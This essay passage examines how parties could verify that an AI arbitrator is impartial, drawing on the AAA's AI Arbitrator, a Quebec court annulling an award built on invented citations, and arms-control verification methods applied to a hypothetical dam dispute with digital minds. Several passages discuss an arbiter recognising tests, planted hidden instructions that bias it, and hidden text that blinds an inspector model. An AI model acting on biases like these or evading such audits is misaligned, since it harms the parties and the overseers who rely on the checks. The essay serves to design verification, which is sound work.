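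The law firm Travers Smith points out that parties would also like to know how often the human confirms or overturns the AI's decision. A high approval rate could mean that the drafts are good, or that arbitrators defer to them. Gorer notes that people who review a machine's recommendations often accept them even when they contain errors. The AAA could distinguish the two explanations by adding errors to drafts from closed cases and asking arbitrators to review them. If arbitrators approved 98% of ordinary drafts and 80% of the faulty ones, their approval would be weak evidence that a draft was sound.

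A party may not know which version of the model handled its case either, because the rules don't require the AAA to disclose it. Updates can change who wins. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service, report that in a set of 99 consumer disputes, a newer version of Claude switched ten outcomes from the customer to the company and only one the other way. They propose that institutions disclose the model and version, keep lists of approved models, and let parties challenge a model whose known leanings give grounds for suspicion.

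### An award that a court set aside

A care provider in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. In August 2025 a human arbitrator rejected the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline. The arbitrator had relied on one article and four decisions. When the provider and its trade association looked them up, nobody could find the article, and the decisions did not exist.

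In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

The court considered who had made the decision but refused to reopen the arbitrator's interpretation of the law, since a judge can't set aside an award just for being wrong. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten, and they were entitled to that person's own judgment. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. The court inferred it from the invented citations, which was enough because a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities.

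The Quebec Superior Court did not ban arbitrators from using AI. It said that an award might stand if the AI's role was small or concerned a minor point. In this case, the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's reasoning were invented, and a more careful check might have changed the result.

The court did not have to decide whether the arbitrator or the AI was biased, but its principle could still help in the dam dispute. If the data centre's operator replaced the agreed arbiter with another model, the town could argue that the arbiter it had chosen never made the ruling, and could use an attestation as evidence.

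Evidence like that in the Quebec case will probably become rarer. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without obvious signs such as hallucinations. An arbitrator who signed an AI's draft without reading it would leave no such sign if all its citations were real.

US courts may be less willing to intervene. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would lead them to do so. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* describes LaPaglia v. Valve, a petition in California that asked a federal court to set aside an award partly because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to draft it.

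### Whether US law could call an AI partial

Evans (2026) argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* that US courts cannot enforce an award made by an AI alone. The argument depends on reading the Federal Arbitration Act as people would have understood it in 1925. An "arbitrator" then meant a human being, and words such as "partiality", "corruption" and "misconduct" assume a human who could be guilty of them. Two parties can still agree to follow an AI's decision, just as they can agree to toss a coin, and their contract may bind them. However, a court could not confirm the decision as an award under the Act.

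The main opposing argument is that arbitration rests on consent. The law professor Imre Szalai argues that the Act's flexible approach should let parties choose an AI. Evans replies that the Supreme Court has already refused to let parties add their own grounds for setting an award aside, so they can't redefine "arbitrator" either. That reply is open to question because the Supreme Court case concerned a list of grounds that the Act sets out, whereas the Act doesn't define an arbitrator. Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a "person", but thinks each state could then decide whether to permit AI arbitration.

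Evans also rejects treating a model's bias as the equivalent of a human's partiality, partly on the grounds that current AI systems only simulate judgment. That claim is more controversial than the argument from the 1925 wording, which doesn't depend on it.

If Evans is right about "partiality" and a court still enforced an AI's award, the losing side might have strong evidence of directional bias, such as a lopsided result from hundreds of paired cases, but no legal ground for using it. Evans therefore suggests that if Congress wants to allow AI arbitration, it should make systematic bias a ground for setting an award aside and let courts examine how the system works. Evans also proposes bias tests, audits of training data and continued monitoring.

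Evans thinks the AAA's service is probably lawful because a human arbitrator makes the final decision. To really make that decision, the arbitrator must have the time, expertise and information to evaluate the AI's work, and be free to reject it. The parties can't easily check any of this, since they never see the AI's draft and have agreed not to call the arbitrator as a witness.

### The EU's rules

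The "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act includes AI systems that help judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers systems for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration.

As Akin explains, most of the Act's duties fall on the system's provider, who must manage risks and meet standards for data quality, accuracy, transparency and security. An institution that uses the system must arrange human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents. The Act also requires technical documentation, which regulators can demand but the parties to a dispute have no general right to read. The Act therefore helps parties mainly by giving regulators access, and the parties have to trust the regulators.

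These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

### When one party is digital

In the AAA's cases, the AI has no obvious reason to side with either party, because both are humans or businesses that humans run. In a dispute between humans and digital minds, the AI would be the same kind of thing as one of the parties, which could give it a reason to favor that party.

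International arbitration partly solves a similar problem. When the International Chamber of Commerce appoints a sole arbitrator, it normally picks someone whose nationality differs from both parties'. The town and the digital minds have no third group to choose from, unless both would accept an uploaded human. Each side might see an uploaded human as belonging to the other.

Tests based on appearances would also become harder to apply. Each side might reasonably suspect any AI of favouring the other, and if that suspicion were enough to disqualify an arbiter, none could serve. The parties would have to agree on which connections are grounds for objection. They could require disclosure of who trained the arbiter, who paid for it, who hosts it, and whether it shares weights with a party. If the arbiter runs on the same weights as a claimant, the other party could reasonably object without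 first proving bias, just as it could if a judge were hearing a twin's case.

The AAA's main safeguard, the human signature, would reassure only the humans. Suppose the arbiter correctly drafts an award of 10 megawatts for the town and 20 for the digital minds, and the human reviewer changes it to 15 each. Under the AAA's rules, the digital minds would never see the draft, so they would not know that the reviewer had reduced their share.

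Publishing the draft beside the final award would let both sides see what the reviewer changed. One change might be a sensible correction. But if a reviewer changed the split in 15 cases and 14 of the changes favoured humans, chance would be a poor explanation, because a result at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 0.1% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The reviewer could still have been correcting drafts that were biased towards digital minds, so the parties would need to test the arbiter to find out whether the reviewer was adding a bias or removing one.

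Consent would also protect the two sides unequally. A party that refuses the AI Arbitrator normally gets an ordinary arbitration with a human in charge. The town might be happy with that, but the digital minds might expect a human to be worse and so accept an AI they had barely been able to test.

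## Verification run jointly by the two sides

The town and the digital minds could run the checks together, so that neither has to rely on evidence from the other, the developer or an institution. The closest precedent is arms control, where rivals have had to trust readings from the same measuring device.

### A device that shows only pass or fail

Suppose one country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead and another sends inspectors to watch. The inspectors want proof that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the host can't let them measure it freely, because the measurements would reveal the design. An *information barrier* takes the secret measurements, compares them with an agreed standard, and displays only whether the object passed. In an ideal system, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), the barrier serves as a trusted third party.

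When inspectors use a measuring device, the host must be sure it can't leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure its readings are genuine. An audit of the arbiter would raise similar fears. The developer might worry that auditors will leak the weights, and each claimant might worry that the other will learn which wording the arbiter favors. Whoever doesn't control the equipment might suspect that the results are fake.

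The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first version. A detector recorded gamma rays, and a battery-powered unit compared their energies with those of the declared material, showed a green or red light, and deleted the data. The light gave inspectors very little information, so the two countries considered joint design essential. They used standard parts, and before the device was used, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and let them examine the original.

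They tested the device in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The light was green all four times, and both teams reported high confidence. But the host had supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors had not checked that it was genuine. Some of their seals had also peeled off the painted walls.

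The next exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went less well. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the host put security first, withholding the building plans and refusing to discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors wondered whether the host could fake the readings, and they never settled on an inspection plan. A US-UK exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that confidence is easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

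Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. They warn that inspectors can mistake one for the other. The teams in 2009 became friendlier as they worked, but friendliness doesn't make a faked reading easier to spot. The town's engineers could also mistake trust for confidence after a few friendly weeks with the digital minds' auditors.

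### Using one device and taking another apart

Each side wants to be the last to inspect the device in private. The host fears that the inspectors will plant a transmitter, and the inspectors fear that the host will rig the display. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose random selection:

1. The two sides design the device together.
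2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
3. The inspectors pick one copy to use and at least one other to take home.
4. At home, they take that copy apart and compare it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen device and then use it.

The host never lets the inspectors open the device that will handle its secrets, but it can't know in advance which copy that will be. Suppose it makes ten copies and the inspectors can spot any rigged one they dismantle. If they dismantle only one, the host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that they use a rigged copy and dismantle an unrigged one. If they dismantle all nine of the others, its best plan is to rig one, which works 10% of the time.

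Someone must guard every copy throughout. MacArthur and colleagues say that the practical side of random selection is not well understood, and they assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed.

The town and the digital minds can compare two copies of a model by their hashes, so they would need random selection for computers but not for weights. Modern chips are hard to check even when taken apart. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that a chip's parts can be too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. They therefore built an information barrier with no software or digital logic from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, only 15 of which carry the sensitive signal. The device counts neutrons in two agreed time windows, which was enough to tell enriched uranium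 from depleted uranium. Someone could still substitute a rigged component, and inspectors would also have to check the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

A device with 500 components could not run an arbiter. At most, the parties could use it for a simple job, such as counting how many rulings went to each side.

### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Another approach avoids collecting the secret data at all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number:

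1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair hold the same number of marbles, which she chooses at random and keeps secret.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that their buckets match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, he accepts that the bags were equal.

Bob learns almost nothing about the number in the bags because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice rigged one pair, there is a 1 in 10 chance that Bob leaves her that pair.

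Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggested that such a protocol could expose a warhead with missing material. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a test using steel and aluminium cubes instead of a warhead. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons create bubbles. The host secretly preloads them with the "negative" of a genuine item. A genuine item then brings every detector to about 1,200 bubbles, the same count as with no item present, while a fake leaves a pattern. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which item, so the host can't be sure of matching a fake item with a fake preload.

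The matching item produced only random variation (*p* = 0.47). Three altered arrangements were unmistakable, but swapping one steel cube for aluminium gave *p* = 0.013, and the parties would have to decide whether that counts as cheating. With *n* items including the reference, and a chance *β* that a mismatch goes unnoticed, a cheating host escapes with probability of at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

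For ten items and *β* = 0.1, this is 19%, and repeating the inspection lowers it.

These methods can only confirm that an item matches a reference. Inspectors can take the reference from a weapon they pick at random from those in service, assuming that a country wouldn't deploy fake weapons. The town and the digital minds have no arbiter already known to be impartial to use as a reference, so they have to test for impartiality directly. They can still use the same order of steps, in which the side that could cheat commits itself first and the other side then chooses at random.

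### Proposals for agreements about AI

Countries may one day want to verify agreements about AI. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which recommends monitoring computations as they happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips to act as the trusted third party that rival powers can't otherwise find.

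Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Verifiers must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owner says, and that there are no undeclared ones. In the dam dispute, they would confirm that the arbiter's tests ran as described, and that nobody was secretly running another arbiter. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

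- security features inside the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work adds up
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies

In July 2025, they judged that the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. The first three could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one to three years for secure signing on chips and one to five for tamper-evident chips. Many AI chips can already sign messages, but it is unclear how well these chips would withstand a determined attacker.

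The methods that are ready now depend mostly on human witnesses, which suits the town better than it suits the digital minds. If AI systems work for the arbiter's developer, a whistleblower programme should let them report too.

Some engineers want to avoid relying on chips that both sides must trust. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a design by nacicankaya and several collaborators in which each side supplies a monitoring device that only it trusts. Glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so each side can see what the other's device sends and recompute it. A splitter has no transistors or software, so it is much easier to inspect than a chip. The team has tested the design only in simulation. It is meant to stop secrets from leaving a data centre, but it can't reliably catch hidden messages going in. That is a serious gap for the town, which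 would worry most about a secret instruction to favour the data centre.

### An illustration of a joint check

The illustrative procedure below combines these ideas with methods from earlier sections. It is not an existing proposal, and the numbers are invented.

| Step | Distrust it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides list the irrelevant features and set a tolerance for bias. | One side might redefine bias after seeing the results. | The list may itself favour one side. |
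| 2. Each side writes 5,000 paired cases and publishes a hash of them. | One side might write all the cases, or change its own later. | Neither side may think of the case that matters. |
| 3. The developer publishes hashes of the weights, software and instructions. Only then does anyone reveal the cases. | The developer might tune the arbiter to the test. | The arbiter may recognise a test. |
| 4. Each side supplies ten identical computers. A joint draw picks one from each set, and the other side dismantles the rest. | A computer might be rigged. | Nobody can fully inspect a modern chip. |
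| 5. Both chosen computers run every case, and the sides compare the rulings. | One side might report false results. | Both computers may share a flaw. |
| 6. Each side's auditors examine the model's internals for the same number of hours. | The tests might miss a hidden bias. | One side's auditors may be more skilled. |
| 7. The sides publish only the results they agreed to publish. | An audit might reveal the weights or the wording that wins. | The auditors remember what they saw. |
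| 8. They repeat the check at random times. | Someone might change the arbiter later. | A change for a single hearing may escape. |

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses commitments similar to those in the second and third steps to let countries verify warhead records without disclosing sensitive details.

The fourth step needs a draw that neither side can control, and Nacicankaya's design includes a method that would work. The two sides number the computers from 0 to 9. Each side secretly picks a digit, attaches a long random string, and publishes a hash of the two together. The string prevents the other side from finding the digit by hashing all ten and seeing which one matches. Both sides then reveal their digits. If the town picked 7 and the digital minds picked 8, the sum is 15, and its last digit selects computer 5. Whoever reveals second can work out the result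 first and might refuse to continue, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed check.

The sides should publish separate results for the two halves of the test, because a combined result can hide bias. Suppose that in the town's 5,000 pairs, the digital side wins both copies 300 times and the human side 200 times, and that in the digital minds' pairs the numbers are reversed. The combined result is an even 500 to 500, although a split as uneven as 300 to 200 would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tests. The arbiter probably favors the digital side in the kind of dispute that worries the town and the human side in the kind that worries the digital minds.

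Rechecking the arbiter at random hearings works best against long-lasting changes. If the sides recheck it at 5% of hearings, they have a 95% chance of catching a change that lasts for 60 hearings, but only a 5% chance of catching one made for a single hearing. They should therefore always check it at a hearing as important as the one about the dam.

### What the digital minds can believe

A host who could make a forged proof look valid to the digital minds could also fake the whole joint check, including the auditors and the computer's passing result.

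The British inspectors in Norway also had to rely on the host's equipment. For some protection, they added glitter to the host's seals, photographed the random patterns, and compared the photographs in an office where they could use their own software. The digital minds could try using a secret key in place of the glitter, but a host who can read their memory could copy the key. They most need an equivalent of the inspectors' office, which would be a computer that they control.

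The town may be reluctant to allow this. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, partly to protect those minds from abuse. The town might instead accept the arrangement used for checking proofs, in which copies of the digital minds' auditor run on machines whose owners have little reason to cooperate with one another.

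MacArthur and colleagues note that most arms-control agreements are reciprocal, which gives a host reason to behave well, since it will be the inspector next time. The digital minds can't count on this, because the town's residents will never have to live on a computer the digital minds own.

The more often the digital minds think humans would fake a pass, the less a pass should reassure them. Suppose that before the audit they think the arbiter is as likely to be biased as impartial, and that a real audit would always be correct. If they expect humans to fake a pass for every biased arbiter, a pass should leave their probability that the arbiter is impartial at 50%. If they expect humans to do so for one biased arbiter in ten, a pass should raise it to 91%.

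Developers already put AI systems in invented scenarios to see how they behave. As these tests become more realistic, a digital mind has a harder time knowing that an audit is real.

### Promises to digital minds

A believable promise not to stage audits would help both sides, because digital minds that can't trust any audit have little reason to accept a ruling against them. A promise never to deceive an AI would probably be too broad, since developers use invented scenarios to find dangerous behaviour. Developers could instead promise to tell the truth in any message that carries a particular signature, and continue to run tests without that signature.

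This has two weaknesses. A host could make a digital mind accept a forged signature, just as it could a forged proof. A developer could also train digital minds to believe in a promise that nobody made.

Humans might also break the promise once it became expensive to keep. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that the systems can be compensated later for restrictions that safety requires now. The town could adapt this by storing copies of the digital minds and giving a trustee money to pay them if a later review found that the audit had been staged. But a host willing to stage an audit might also delete the copies. Since US law doesn't treat AI systems as legal persons, the digital minds would probably also need a human or an organisation to sue on their behalf.

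The payment would be more credible if several organisations held the copies and the money, and if humans had already kept smaller promises to AI systems when doing so was to their own disadvantage. The digital minds would need some way to confirm that record too.

### An inspector that forgets

Human auditors can't forget what they saw inside the arbiter. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private computers with full access, report whether it found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. The mind's source code could be public, so everyone could check how it works.

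An inspector like this could examine the arbiter's weights and training records and answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, such as whether the arbiter treats this particular dam differently from others, so neither side would learn how to write a winning submission. Rowstron's AI auditor, which answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", works similarly. It keeps no memory between sessions, and its design calls for letting anyone involved inspect its code.

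Errors are harder to correct if the inspector forgets what it saw, because nobody can later ask it why it reached its conclusion. Rowstron's auditor leaves an encrypted record of its reasoning that only the owner of the inspected files can open. In the dam dispute, that owner could be the developer, who might prefer to keep an embarrassing record closed. The parties could instead encrypt the record so that a judge can open it on appeal.

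Publishing the inspector's code doesn't show that the inspector is fair. If it runs on a language model, it needs testing just as the arbiter does. Publication also lets the developer practise on the inspector as easily as on a copy, so the developer could search privately for hidden text that makes it miss a planted bias.

The parties would also need evidence that the inspector's memories were erased and that nobody had kept a copy of it from before the erasure. If the inspector is itself a digital mind, it may have a say in this. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent.

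### Who should appoint the inspector

An inspector built on the same model as the arbiter would probably miss some of the arbiter's biases, since models tend to favour other models that make similar mistakes. If the inspector ran on the same model as the digital minds, the town might worry that it would favour them. As with an audit by the other side, a reported bias would be easier to confirm than a finding of no bias.

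The two sides could each name one inspector and have those two choose a third. Suppose each inspector misses a real bias 30% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Here is how two voting rules would perform.

| The panel reports a bias if | Misses a real bias | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least two inspectors find one | 22% | 0.7% |
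| At least one inspector finds one | 3% | 14% |

The figures would be worse if the inspectors ran on similar models. Also, if each side's inspector always backed the side that named it out of loyalty, the third inspector would decide every dispute alone.

The panel could avoid this by acting on evidence instead of votes. Any inspector could report a bias, but would have to supply a test the others could rerun. Loyalty would then be useful, because the town's inspector would search hardest for a bias against humans and the digital minds' inspector for a bias against digital minds. Neither would have much reason to look for a bias that hurts someone else, such as farmers downstream who also need the water.
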